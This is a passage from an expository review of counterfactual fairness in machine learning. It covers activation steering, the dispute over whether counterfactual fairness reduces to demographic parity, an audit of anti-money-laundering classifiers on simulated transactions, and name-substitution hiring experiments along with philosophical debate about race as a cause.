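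If an auditor is willing to construct a counterfactual record for each person, there is a simple way to stop effects from cancelling: ignore their signs. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, use the average

(1/n) Σ |P(Ŷ = 1 | x′) − P(Ŷ = 1 | x)|

where x is a person's record and x′ its counterfactual version. For the 100 people above, this is 0.40. With yes-or-no predictions it equals the flip rate, and with probabilities it also counts changes too small to alter a decision.

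They apply it to TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, with race as the protected attribute. The tasks are predicting urinary tract infections in young children and predicting reoffending in the COMPAS data. They construct the counterfactual records in two ways. One changes only the race field, which makes the measure an average absolute input flip. In the other, a language model also rewrites whatever it predicts race would have affected. A program then discards rewritten records that conflict with a causal graph inferred from the data, leaving 271 of 398 records for the children and 2,853 of 3,696 for the defendants. This second method still assumes equations for each person, but they are inside the language model, where nobody can inspect them.

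To reduce the effect, they use activation steering. They take the difference between the network's internal values for the original and counterfactual records as the direction that represents race, and add a multiple of it while the network runs. This requires no retraining. They learned four such directions, one for each pairing of task and counterfactual type, and tried each on both tasks. The average absolute effect fell in seven of the eight combinations and rose by 0.165 in the other.

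Directions learned from simple flips reduced the effect by 0.09 to 0.15 where they worked, but lowered accuracy by up to 5.5 percentage points. Those learned from the rewritten records reduced the effect by only 0.02 to 0.09 and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. Most of the reduction was in the direct effect, and in several settings the indirect effect stayed the same or grew slightly. In one test on the children's data, the average fell by 0.021, but no predicted class changed. An audit of decisions should therefore also report the flip rate.

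*Testing for Causal Fairness* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares whole distributions of predictions rather than just their averages. Suppose everyone's score is 0.5 under A = 0, but under A = 1 half the scores are 0.2 and half are 0.8. The average effect is zero, although the distributions are different. The paper measures such differences with a kernel distance, scaled from 0 to 1, which compares how similar predictions are within each distribution and between the two. A model fails the test and is judged unfair only if the distance exceeds a chosen tolerance. Without a tolerance, a model that rates photographs of men at 73% and of women at 73.5% would fail with enough data.

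This detects more than a difference in averages, but it doesn't show how each person's prediction changes. In the 100-person example, the classifier accepts 50 people and rejects 50 under both values of A, so the distance between the two distributions is zero even though 40 people's predictions change.

### Does counterfactual fairness amount to equal group rates?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the stronger standard adds very little to demographic parity, which here means that predictions have the same distribution in every group. They offer two theorems:

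- A counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. It depends only on unobserved factors that are independent of A, so its predictions are independent of A too.
- Any predictor that satisfies demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair by a trivial modification. Call its prediction the person's unobserved factor, and let the new predictor output that factor. Changing A then changes nothing.

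They also repeated the law-school experiment and added a simple method that uses no causal model. It standardises predictions within each combination of race and sex, then puts them on a common scale. Its error was 0.919, against 0.936 for the ability model. The remainder model did better, at 0.908, but its predictions differed between the groups far more than chance could explain. The remainders also differed between groups, so the assumption that they are independent of race and sex was false.

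Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He accepts the first theorem in the special case where A shares no causes with the other inputs and the criterion forbids every causal path from A. The theorem fails when there is a confounder. For example, a lender that decides by age alone is counterfactually fair with respect to sex, but approves men and women at different rates if the men are older.

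Silva rejects the second theorem with a counterexample close to Rosenblatt and Witter's own simple method. His predictor reports how many standard deviations an applicant's score is above the group's average, so both groups have the same distribution of predictions. Suppose an applicant's prediction is 1. If their actual score and the score they would have had in the other group are both normally distributed and have a correlation of ρ, the prediction after changing A is ρ on average. It is certain to stay at 1 only if ρ = 1. We can't estimate ρ from any data, because nobody has both scores. Silva argues that naming the prediction after an unobserved factor does not make it a cause of anything.

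Silva is right about the definition. In the 100-person example, too, the group rates are equal but the flip rate is 40%. Rosenblatt and Witter say that their theorem lets the analyst choose the causal model. Read that way, the theorem is a useful warning that an institution that picks its own equations can certify any classifier with equal group rates as counterfactually fair. Equal rates are also a practical check on the equations. Rehill (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression with Double Machine Learning*, extends the remainder model to flexible machine-learning methods and regards roughly equal group averages as a guard against a badly wrong model.

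*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the first theorem for a model of Berkeley's admissions without confounding. Under that model, a counterfactually fair university would have to admit men and women at equal rates, whatever departments they chose. Kusner and colleagues address this problem with a path-specific version of counterfactual fairness, which leaves out paths the analyst considers acceptable, such as a free choice of department.

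### Can removing the effect leave everyone worse off?

The other dispute is about the consequences of requiring counterfactual fairness. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) simulates 100,000 applicants to a college with limited places. One racial group has had fewer educational opportunities, which lowers its preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and test score, and it wants a diverse class and students who will graduate. To be counterfactually fair, it has to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of score.

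The proof starts with the applicants who have the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires their chance to stay the same if their race changes, which could give them any of a range of other scores. Their chance must therefore equal an average of the chances of applicants in the other group with those scores. An average can equal the maximum only if everything in it equals the maximum. So if every score is possible after the change, everyone in the other group must have the highest chance, and by the same argument so must everyone in the first group. Adding age as an input that race doesn't affect would let the college select by age, but still not by score.

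A lottery produces fewer graduates and a less diverse class than the college could get with a separate cutoff for each group. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, even when counterfactual fairness doesn't force a lottery, some other policy is better for every decision-maker who values both graduation and diversity, however they weigh the two. Applicants who would win a place in the lottery but miss the cutoff would disagree that the other policy is better, as would someone who values counterfactual fairness for its own sake.

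The lottery result also depends on how a person's two possible scores are related. Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that if changing race moved every score by the same constant, the college could be counterfactually fair by using cutoffs for each race that differ by that constant. The remainder model assumes such a constant shift, which they consider unrealistic because race probably affects scores in complex ways. The ability model doesn't resolve the problem either. A student's knowledge stays the same when race changes, but the college has only an estimate of it, and that estimate would change if the student's luck in the exam had been different.

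Silva's note separates predictions from decisions, though it doesn't address this result. Counterfactual fairness, he argues, constrains a prediction about one person, and the institution can then combine predictions with other aims, such as a minimum intake from some background. Nilforoshan and colleagues apply the criterion to the admission decision itself, so the distinction limits how far their theorem applies. But a prediction stripped of race's influence may still be wrong about who will graduate. Silva acknowledges that an applicant admitted on such a prediction may face a real risk of failure, and suggests that institutions share the burden, for example by making it easier to transfer to another programme.

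Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather drop the constraint and include the value of diversity in the goal that the policy maximises. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) also focuses on the goal, after giving an example in which every counterfactually fair policy seems unfair. A college could also settle for the weaker standard of a zero average effect. With no confounding, this requires only equal admission rates, which the college can achieve without a lottery by using separate cutoffs, if the law permits them. The objection is to forcing individual effects to zero, so an auditor can still measure an effect.

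## Money-laundering alerts: auditing three trained classifiers

Banks have to watch for money laundering, the movement of criminal funds to hide where they came from, and many use classifiers to choose which transfers an investigator should check. Regulators encourage banks to consider where a customer lives and whether money crosses borders. They also expect automated decisions not to depend on protected attributes without good reason, which can conflict with the first aim. For example, a foreign student with a new account and regular transfers from abroad matches several official warning signs without having done anything wrong.

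Multerer and colleagues audited three money-laundering classifiers, with the sender's country as the protected attribute A and the account's activity as the mediator M. They consider a direct effect of country unfair, but an effect through activity potentially acceptable. Because they trained the classifiers themselves, they could rerun them on altered records.

### Simulated transfers and illustrative countries

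Banks rarely release transaction records, and most laundering in real records goes undetected. The audit therefore uses simulated data from *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša et al., 2023). In the simulation, people and companies pay wages, buy supplies and move money between banks, while a few criminals launder their income. The program tracks the source of all funds, so it labels every laundering transaction correctly. The version used in the audit has 5,078,345 transactions between 515,088 accounts, and 5,177 of the transactions (0.1%) are laundering.

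The data do not include countries, so Multerer and colleagues assigned each bank one based on its name or, failing that, the currency it sent most often. The labels are only illustrative. "Finland" means a group of simulated accounts, and the results are not evidence about the real country.

They measured an account's activity as log(number of transactions + 1) + log(volume in thousands of dollars + 1). Activity averages 13.7 for transactions from the United States, which make up 45% of the data. For the 21 other countries with more than 30,000 transactions, the averages are between 9.4 and 11.4.

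XGBoost combines many small decision trees and scores each transaction from its row in a table. The other two classifiers, GNN-GIN and GNN-PNA, are graph neural networks. They represent accounts as points and transactions as links, and pass information along the links, so an account's score also depends on the accounts it transacts with.

Multerer and colleagues trained each classifier with and without the country and activity data. They report precision (the share of alerts that are really laundering), recall (the share of laundering that triggers an alert) and F1, an average of the two that is high only when both are high.

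| | XGBoost | GNN-GIN | GNN-PNA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 without country and activity | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| F1 with country and activity | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Precision with both | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Recall with both | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

GNN-GIN gained by far the most from the extra data. GNN-PNA was already much better than the others and hardly improved.

### Simulate and rerun

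To find the average prediction if every sender were in country a, the auditor goes through these steps:

1. Fix the trained classifier, including the score at which it raises an alert.
2. Fit a model that predicts an account's activity from its country and the other inputs.
3. Set the sender's country to a in every transaction.
4. Replace each sender's activity with the model's prediction for country a. Transactions that really came from a keep their real activity.
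5. Run the classifier on the altered records.
6. Average the predictions, counting an alert as 1 and no alert as 0.

Doing this for country a and for the United States gives the total effect. A third run, with country a but the activity expected in the United States, separates the direct effect from the indirect one.

Alerts are rare, so the differences are tiny as shares of all transactions. Multerer and colleagues therefore divide each effect by the classifier's alert rate when every sender is set to the United States. A relative effect of 0.50 means 50% more alerts than in that baseline. The medians across the 21 countries are:

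| Median relative effect | XGBoost | GNN-GIN | GNN-PNA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 0.49 | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Direct | −0.01 | −0.14 | 0.09 |
| Indirect | 0.51 | −0.14 | −0.15 |

(Each median comes from a separate ranking of the countries, so the direct and indirect medians need not add up to the total.)

GNN-GIN's effects differ widely between countries, which the medians don't show. Its total effect ranges from −0.85 for Canada to 4.44 for Saudi Arabia, while GNN-PNA's stays between −0.27 and 0.28.

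Under GNN-GIN, the direct and indirect effects for Finland nearly cancel. The direct effect is +0.88, meaning that a Finnish label almost doubles the number of alerts when activity stays at American levels. Switching to Finnish activity levels then removes nearly all of the additional alerts, an indirect effect of −0.82. The total effect is only +0.06, so an auditor who looked only at the total would conclude that being Finnish rather than American hardly matters.

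### Percentages printed as shares

Multerer and colleagues give XGBoost's baseline alert rate as 0.248. For GNN-GIN the figure is 0.093, and for GNN-PNA it is 0.035. Read as shares, they would mean that XGBoost flags a quarter of all transactions. The detection scores provide a check, because there are two ways to count the laundering that a classifier catches. It is the laundering rate times the recall, and also the alert rate times the precision. Therefore:

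alert rate = laundering rate × recall / precision

Multerer and colleagues tested the classifiers on the last 17% of the transactions. *Federated Layer-Wise Exchange for Cross-Client Money Laundering Pattern Detection* (Ceydeli, Wang and Atasu, 2026) splits the same data by day and counts 1,611 laundering transactions among the 863,900 in its test period, or 0.186%. At that rate, the alert rate for XGBoost should be about 0.186% × 0.27 / 0.14 = 0.36%. The table compares estimates calculated this way with the printed baselines, read as percentages, and with the flip rates, which Multerer and colleagues give as 0.0015, 0.0021 and 0.0014.

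| Per 100,000 transactions | XGBoost | GNN-GIN | GNN-PNA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts implied by precision and recall | 360 | 215 | 174 |
| Alerts with every sender set to the United States | 248 | 93 | 35 |
| Predictions that change under that intervention | 150 | 210 | 140 |

The baselines must be percentages. If XGBoost flagged 24,800 of every 100,000 transactions, its precision would be below 1%, not 14%, even if it caught all the laundering. The flip rates also imply this, because changing 150 predictions can't raise the number of alerts from 360 to 24,800.

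GNN-GIN raises 93 alerts per 100,000 transactions when every sender is American. Relative to this baseline, Finland's direct effect adds 0.88 × 93 = 82 alerts and its indirect effect removes 0.82 × 93 = 76. The result is 99 alerts, 6 more than the baseline.

The flip rates are very small as a share of all transactions, as Multerer and colleagues say, but large relative to the number of transactions flagged. A classifier that flags 35 transactions in 100,000 and changes its prediction for 140 is not stable in any useful sense.

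GNN-PNA also appears to lose most of its alerts when every sender is given the same country, a problem that the relative effects don't show. Assuming the audit used the test period, setting every sender to the United States cuts this network's alerts from about 174 to 35. That drop of 139 almost equals the 140 flips, so nearly every flip would be a lost alert. (With the whole dataset's laundering rate, the starting figure would be 95, still far above 35.) The American label can't be the main reason, because setting every sender to any of the other 21 countries gives between 26 and 45 alerts.

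GNN-PNA's small relative effects come from runs in which it has stopped raising most of its alerts. All these runs give every sender the same country and most senders a predicted level of activity. The network may respond badly to predicted activity, or it may rely on differences between the countries of connected accounts, which largely disappear when all senders share one. The second explanation would mean GNN-PNA uses country heavily in a way that comparisons between these runs can't detect.

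### A nearly uniform indirect effect

Under XGBoost, the indirect effect lies between 0.45 and 0.63 for 18 of the 21 countries. These values should be somewhat similar, because every comparison uses the United States as the baseline and American accounts are much more active than accounts from any other country. If XGBoost flags less active accounts more often, lowering activity from American levels to those of almost any other country should add a similar number of alerts.

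But the differences between countries don't fit this explanation well. Switzerland and Portugal have the same average activity, 10.14, but their indirect effects are 0.09 and 0.51. Finland's activity is the closest to the American level, yet its indirect effect of 0.57 is above the median.

Replacing each account's activity with a fitted value could also produce a uniform effect. The fitted value is an average over accounts with the same country and other inputs, so it omits the background factor U_M that makes those accounts differ. Suppose country has no effect on activity, and otherwise identical accounts have an activity of 7 or 13 with equal probability. Suppose also that the classifier raises 100 alerts per 100,000 transactions at both levels but 300 at an activity of 10. The real accounts then generate 100 alerts per 100,000 transactions. Replacing their activity with the fitted value,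 which is 10 for all of them, triples that rate even though country affects nothing.

American transactions keep their real activity in the baseline run but receive fitted values in every other run, so any distortion from the fitted values would affect all 21 comparisons. If American transactions produce 45% of the 248 baseline alerts, they account for about 112. To explain an effect of 0.5 on its own, the distortion would have to add another 124, more than doubling that number. This is possible, since the activity model's typical error is 1.87, about half the gap between American accounts and the rest.

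One result suggests that part of the effect is real. Setting every sender to American reduces XGBoost's alerts from about 360 to 248, and all of the change is in transactions from other countries, whose activity is replaced with fitted American values. A distortion would have to add alerts for American transactions and remove them for the others, whereas a real tendency to flag less active accounts would explain both changes.

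The activity model might then be the reason so many countries have about the same effect. It is also built from decision trees. Because the United States is the largest and most unusual country, the trees may separate it from the rest and make few distinctions among the others.

The simplest test for the distortion is to replace American senders' activity with fitted values while keeping the senders American. Any change in the alert rate would come from the replacement alone.

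The usual remedy is to draw the mediator at random from its fitted distribution, as *Causal mediation analysis* (2021) describes, and average the predictions over many draws. This preserves the variation that a single fitted value removes. A variant in the same paper keeps observed mediators in one group and simulates them only in the other, so mixing real and replaced values is not a mistake in itself. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) extends the simulation to two mediators, drawing the second conditional on the first. Another option is to shift each account's real activity by the predicted difference between the two countries, like the remainder model for law-school grades. This assumes that each account's remainder would stay the same.

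None of these remedies solves the positivity problem. Each bank is in only one country, so the data contain no examples of how active its customers would be in another country. The activity model takes the bank as an input and has to extrapolate from other banks.

### When neighbours change too

The graph networks complicate the intervention because an account's score depends partly on its neighbours, so the interference occurs inside the classifier. In the admissions example with a fixed number of places, one applicant's sex affected other applicants' chances, but the classifier judged each applicant separately.

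Suppose a network raises 100 alerts per 100,000 transactions from American accounts that deal only with other Americans. Labelling the sender as foreign adds 50 alerts, and labelling all its neighbours as foreign too adds another 150, for a total effect of 200. The effect of 50 is relevant to a customer who wants to know whether their nationality triggered an alert, since the total also includes the effect of changing their contacts' countries.

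Multerer and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention on the graph networks is closer to the second kind. They copy the whole graph and change the country wherever it occurs, so they measure a different kind of effect for GNN-GIN and GNN-PNA than for XGBoost.

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, generate one set of altered records in which only the account's own attribute changes, and another in which its neighbours' attributes change. Their strictest criterion requires the network's internal description of an account to have the same distribution however the attribute is assigned across the whole graph. The survey *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) treats both kinds of change as ways to construct a counterfactual.

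Ma and colleagues also allow the attribute to influence who is connected to whom, but the money-laundering audit keeps every link fixed. In reality, country surely affects whom people pay, and the measured total effect leaves out that path.

Setting the sender's country to the United States changes nothing for American senders. None of their predictions flip under XGBoost, but a few do under the graph networks, which suggests that something besides the sender's own country matters. Multerer and colleagues attribute these flips to a preprocessing step that rescales each input by its average and spread, which the audit recalculates after changing the countries. Changes to the countries of neighbours could also be responsible.

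Recalculating the scale is a separate problem, because it changes the classifier, which the audit should hold fixed. It can also hide an effect, because if every account had the same country code, subtracting the new average would leave zero, whichever country it was. The audit can't have erased the country this way, since GNN-GIN's direct effects are large, but reusing the scale from training would be safer. The auditor could then change one account at a time, at least for a random sample, and compare the results with those from changing all accounts at once.

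### Is the model that gains most from country data the least fair?

Multerer and colleagues conclude that GNN-GIN, which benefited most from the additional data, violates their fairness criterion most strongly, and that this illustrates a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Relative effects can mislead in such a comparison, because each classifier has a different baseline. Converting them to alerts, and ignoring whether a country has more or fewer than the United States, gives these medians:

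| Median size of effect, in alerts per 100,000 | XGBoost | GNN-GIN | GNN-PNA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total effect | 122 | 42 | 4 |
| Direct effect | 5 | 36 | 4 |

GNN-GIN has the largest direct effect on either scale, so its rank doesn't depend on the baselines. But XGBoost has by far the largest total effect. Anyone who rejects account activity as a legitimate reason for an alert would call XGBoost the least fair of the three, subject to the doubts about fitted values.

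XGBoost could also treat customers differently by country despite its small direct effect. The country labels come from bank names and currencies, and the classifier receives the sender's bank and currency as inputs, so it could use those instead of the country field. The audit would miss this because it holds the bank and currency fixed.

The evidence for a general link between accuracy gains and unfairness is thin. There are only three classifiers, and XGBoost and GNN-PNA don't follow the pattern. XGBoost gained slightly more in F1 than GNN-PNA, but the median size of its relative direct effect is 0.02, against 0.10 for GNN-PNA. GNN-PNA's F1 gain of 0.02 may also be noise, because F1 varied by about that much when Altman and colleagues trained the same kind of network several times on these data. GNN-GIN's gain of 0.22 is far too large to be explained by such variation.

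The comparison also doesn't show that country data caused the gain, because Multerer and colleagues added country and activity together. Their activity measure covers the entire period of the data, including transactions later than the one being classified, which a real bank wouldn't have yet. Training each network with only one of the two additions would show how much its accuracy depends on country.

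GNN-GIN does seem to have learned something about country from the labels. In the simulated data, Saudi Arabia has a laundering rate of 0.45%, compared with 0.10% for the United States, and it has by far the largest direct effect, 5.90. But France has the second largest, 1.71, with the same laundering rate as the United States. Differences in the recorded rates therefore don't fully explain how the network uses country.

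Better engineering might avoid much of the trade-off. *Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs* (2023) raised the F1 of the same basic network from 0.29 to 0.57 on these simulated data without adding country labels. That gain is larger than the one GNN-GIN got from country and activity combined. Most of it came from letting information travel both ways along a transaction and numbering each account's neighbours, so that the network could detect repeated transfers from the same neighbour. Altman and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.63 with XGBoost by adding features that describe the transaction patterns around each transfer. They withheld account identifiers so that the model could not memorise which accounts were laundering money.

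## Names on job applications: what is changed when race is changed

The researchers who audited the money-laundering classifiers could change every sender's country by editing a file, but nobody can change a job applicant's race that way. Economists who test employers for discrimination instead change the name on the application and count how many employers reply. These experiments provide some of the best evidence of racial discrimination in hiring, but scholars still disagree about what the treatment in them is. The answer also determines whether an auditor can estimate "the effect of race" on a classifier's prediction at all.

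### Two experiments on employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent each employer four invented résumés, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly chose one stronger and one weaker résumé and gave them names typical of Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. The other two got names typical of White Americans, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker.

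To choose the first names, the researchers searched Massachusetts birth certificates from the 1970s for names far more common in one group than the other. For each name, they then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago what race they would expect a person with that name to be. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people don't think of them as Black names, even though they are much more common among Black Americans.

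Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 résumés with White names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black names. The gap is 3.2 percentage points, so a White name raised the callback rate by about 50%. Of all employers, 83% called nobody back, 8.4% favoured the White names, and 3.5% favoured the Black names.

A much larger experiment, published in 2022, found a smaller gap. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Each job received up to eight applications, in pairs with one Black and one White name. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap of 2.1 percentage points is only 9% of the lower rate, perhaps because very large companies discriminate less. The high overall contact rate also makes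 any given percentage-point gap smaller in relative terms.

Kline and colleagues sent up to 1,000 applications to each company, so they could also compare companies. The racial gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies, almost as large as the average gap. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, and expect that at most about one of them was identified wrongly.

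The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but the standard deviation across companies was 2.7 points, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Kusner and colleagues worried about this kind of cancelling, which occurred here among real employers.

### Does the name signal race or class?

Random assignment guarantees that the gaps are effects of names. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge in a footnote that, strictly speaking, they measured the effects of how racially distinctive a name sounds. To treat these as effects of race, we have to assume that names influence employers only through what they suggest about race. But an employer who reads "Latoya" might also assume that the applicant grew up poor.

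Bertrand and Mullainathan used mothers' education to test whether employers were responding to class. For nearly every name, they calculated the share of babies with that name whose mothers had finished high school. If class mattered, names with a higher share should have received more callbacks. The correlation was instead negative among Black women's, Black men's, White women's and White men's names, though never statistically significant. If employers had been inferring poverty from Black names, a better address should also have helped applicants with those names more than applicants with White names, but it did not.

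The test of mothers' education is weak because each group had at most nine names. The groups also don't overlap on this measure of class. The share of educated mothers ranges from 31% to 77% for the Black names and from 81% to 98% for the White ones. This is the same positivity problem as in the census data. The correlations can show whether class matters within a group, but any comparison between the groups at equal class is an extrapolation.

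Kline and colleagues compared first names within each combination of race and sex, and found only differences that chance could explain. In the earlier experiment, callbacks for Black women had ranged from 2.2% for Aisha to 9.6% for Ebony, and the differences among Black women's names were statistically significant. Kline and colleagues had a larger sample, so their result makes it more likely that names within a group are roughly interchangeable, as they would be if employers mainly used them to infer race and sex. Employers might still associate all distinctively Black names equally with poverty. Kline and colleagues doubt that this explanation would help an employer in court, where a judge would probably treat it as a pretext.

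### An attribute that nobody can assign

*Measuring Racial Discrimination* (National Research Council, 2004) notes that because researchers can't assign race, they need some way to translate the results of experiments like these into causal claims about discrimination. The statistician Paul Holland thought it was a mistake to claim that race itself had an effect, and argues in *Causation and Race* (2003) that race is not a causal variable in an important sense of the term.

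Holland argued in a 1986 paper that an effect compares what would happen to the same unit under two treatments, so the unit must be able to receive either one. A patient can take a drug or a placebo, but a person can't receive a different race and remain the same unit. For Holland, a statement about the "effect" of such an attribute only describes an association in a population. The experimenters could put either name on a résumé, however, so the callback gap measures the effect of a name.

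Race still has a role in Holland's approach, because a cause that researchers can assign may have different effects on different groups. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.3 points for White names but only 0.5 points for Black ones. Holland's question would be why better credentials bring a smaller reward. (By my rough calculation, chance could account for the difference between 2.3 and 0.5.)

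Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that what matters is whether race can vary independently of a person's other characteristics, not whether someone would still be the same person after a change of race. If it can't, there is no way to distinguish race causing an outcome from race merely being evidence of it. Often the problem is that too many interventions could count as changing race, each with a different effect. An applicant who complains about last week's rejection isn't asking whether she would have got the job after a lifetime as a White woman, in which case she might never have applied for it.

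### Perceptions, parts and conditions

In 2011, Greiner and Rubin proposed a more specific treatment, the decision-maker's perception of race. An employer could have believed that the same applicant was Black or White, so the comparison is well defined. The applicant's education can stay fixed, as in Rahmattalabi and Xiang's similar suggestion for the income data.

If perceived race is the treatment, the callback gap of 3.2 percentage points probably understates its effect, because some employers won't notice the name or won't connect it with race. Suppose the share of employers who think the applicant is Black is 80 percentage points higher for Black names than for White names, and names affect callbacks only through perceived race. The effect of perceived race is then 3.2 / 0.8 = 4 points, compared with 3.2 points if employers always read the names as intended.

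Weinberger objects that this proposal ties discrimination to details that often don't matter, such as how many people were on the hiring committee and when each of them first saw the name. Perceived race also can't replace race throughout a causal graph, because an employer's belief about an applicant's race today may explain a rejection but not the applicant's worse schooling ten years ago.

Sen and Wasow proposed in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", a collection of elements, some easier to change than others. On this account, an experiment measures the effects of the one or few elements it changes, and no single number is the effect of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan measured the effect of one element, the applicant's name. They arguably measured a second, the applicant's neighbourhood, because they also assigned addresses at random, and addresses in wealthier, more educated or Whiter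 neighbourhoods brought more callbacks.

This is a sensible way to avoid the question of what changing someone's whole race would involve. But Weinberger points out that it doesn't explain how the experimenters chose the names. They chose names to vary what employers would infer about the applicant's race, so the name works as a proxy for race rather than a part of it.

*Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (Suk and Lyu, 2026) develops a more formal method of dividing an attribute into parts. In one example, boys did much better than girls on a basketball question from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Suk and Lyu ask what a girl would have answered if she had had as much exposure to sport as boys typically have, because they consider it ambiguous to ask what she would have answered if she had been a boy.

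In their method, the attribute A has two components, written here as A₁ and A₂. A₁ affects the outcome directly and A₂ affects it through a mediator. The components always have the same value in the observed data, but someone could in principle set them separately. The direct effect is then

E[Y(A₁ = 1, A₂ = a)] − E[Y(A₁ = 0, A₂ = a)]

This resembles the natural direct effect, but an experimenter could create the situation that each term describes. No term combines a person's outcome under A = 1 with the mediator value that person would have had under A = 0. In the name experiments, A₁ would be the name, which the researchers set while keeping the qualifications on the page fixed.

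According to Suk and Lyu, VanderWeele and Robinson argued in 2014 that researchers should frame causal questions around factors that someone could change, such as education and socioeconomic status, rather than race itself. Researchers can then ask how much of a racial disparity would disappear if these factors were equal across groups. The name experiments answer a version of this question, because random assignment makes the résumés equal on average. The callback gap is the disparity that remains between equally qualified applications. It doesn't measure how much equal schooling would narrow the gap between real applicants.

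### When a causal model stands in for an experiment

All these proposals depend on finding something an experimenter could change. Judea Pearl, whose definition of an intervention this field uses, doesn't think a cause has to be something people can manipulate. In an example that Suk and Lyu cite, the moon's gravity causes the tides, although nobody can move the moon. With a correct model of how the tides depend on gravity, we can work out what would happen if gravity were different. In the same way, Kusner and colleagues used equations for grades and test scores to calculate what a law school would have predicted for a student if the student's race had been different.

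In Pearl's terms, the callback gap measures a direct effect of race, because the experimenters fixed the qualifications. As at Berkeley, its size can depend on the baseline, which here is the quality of the résumé. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, the racial gap was 8.5 − 6.2 = 2.3 percentage points for weaker résumés and 10.8 − 6.7 = 4.1 for stronger ones. The overall gap of 3.2 points is an average over about equal numbers of each, so a different mixture might give a different gap.

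The experiment can't measure the total effect, which includes race's influence on the schooling and work experience that real applicants list. To calculate the total effect, an analyst needs the equation that determines qualifications as well as the employer's response. Pearl's approach permits this calculation if the model is right, but the most serious objection to the approach is that no model of this form can be right about race.

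### If race consists partly of its supposed effects

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, accepts that experimenters can get around the practical problem of changing race, but objects that their manipulations reduce race to the signs by which people recognise it. Her title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Eddie Murphy wears white make-up to find out how New York treats a White man.

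She defends the constructivist view that racial categories are products of history rather than biology. Slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law created the categories and gave skin colour and names their social significance. If this is right, a person doesn't have a race independently of these social arrangements. Signs of race, such as a name, also affect how people interpret everything else about a person. Two résumés that differ only in the name may therefore not be "otherwise identical" to an employer, who may view the same college or job differently depending on the applicant's apparent race.

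Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct the argument at modularity, the requirement that each equation in a causal model represent a separate mechanism, so that an analyst can change one equation without changing the others. The do-operator and direct and indirect effects all require modularity.

In the Berkeley model, sex influences the choice of department. If sex is a physical trait that happens to influence people's choices, we can imagine removing this influence without changing anyone's sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue instead that sex, in the sense that matters for discrimination, is a social status, and that many of its so-called effects are part of that status. If being a woman in that society partly means being steered away from science, removing the steering also changes the status, so the model's first two equations are not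 separate.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example using colour. An object's redness doesn't cause it to be crimson. Nobody can turn a crimson object blue without also changing its shade, so an arrow from colour to shade would not represent a mechanism that an experimenter could isolate.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise the further problem of which alternative to imagine when we suppose that someone's race were different. Suppose a lender rejects Nora, who is Latina, and someone claims it would have accepted her if she had not been Latina. Some possible versions of Nora who aren't Latina have the same income and neighbourhood, while others have the income and neighbourhood they would probably have had with a different family history. The claim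 may be true of some versions and false of others, so whether we accept it depends on which similarities to the real Nora we consider important.

Kasirzadeh and Smart take counterfactual fairness to require that everything else about the person stays the same. That describes an input flip better than it describes Kusner and colleagues' method. But Kasirzadeh and Smart's objection applies to that method too, because whoever uses it has to decide what else about the student would have been different.

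Courts face the same choice. Mossé and colleagues discuss *Bostock v. Clayton County*, in which the US Supreme Court considered an employer that had fired a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and concluded that he had suffered sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both comparisons change the man's sex, and data cannot determine which is appropriate.

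On the constructivist account, the callback gap shows how employers respond to a sign of race. Kohler-Hausmann thinks that calling this response discriminatory also requires an account of what makes up the racial category and a moral argument about what is fair in that setting. I find the objection persuasive against models meant to calculate how a person's whole life would have gone under another race. It has less force against the name experiments, where the alternative to each résumé is another résumé whose contents we know exactly.

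### Changing the signal

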